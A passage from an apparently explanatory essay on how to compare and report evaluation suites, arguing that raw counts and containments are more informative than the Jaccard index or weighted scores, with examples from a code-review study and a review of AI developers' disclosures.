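Equal weights are still a choice, and they favour X over Y in our example even if Y's extra flags are real. But a convention that everyone uses is harder to manipulate than a weight chosen for one comparison, and readers can learn its biases. The Jaccard index is therefore a good default for sorting and screening many suites, but a poor basis for deciding to drop a suite or rely on one, because a single number doesn't show what each suite misses.

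### What to report

For those decisions, raw counts and both containments are more useful than any index. A report on A and B could state that A flagged 40 failures, B flagged 200 and they shared 30, so B found 75% of A's flags and A found 15% of B's. It should also give the size of the candidate pool, if known, and how many of each suite's unique flags proved real when checked. Readers can then estimate the total or calculate any index they prefer.

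Some evaluations already report such numbers separately. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* gives separate figures for the share of 265 planted or known bugs that an agent finds and the number of findings a developer has to read. It also reports how often the first finding identifies the bug, for developers who read only that one.

Reporting counts would be a real change for AI developers. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur also recommends that developers publish their decision criteria before making a release decision. An auditor who still wants a weighted index should likewise publish the weights and the reason for them in advance, and report the tie point with the result.
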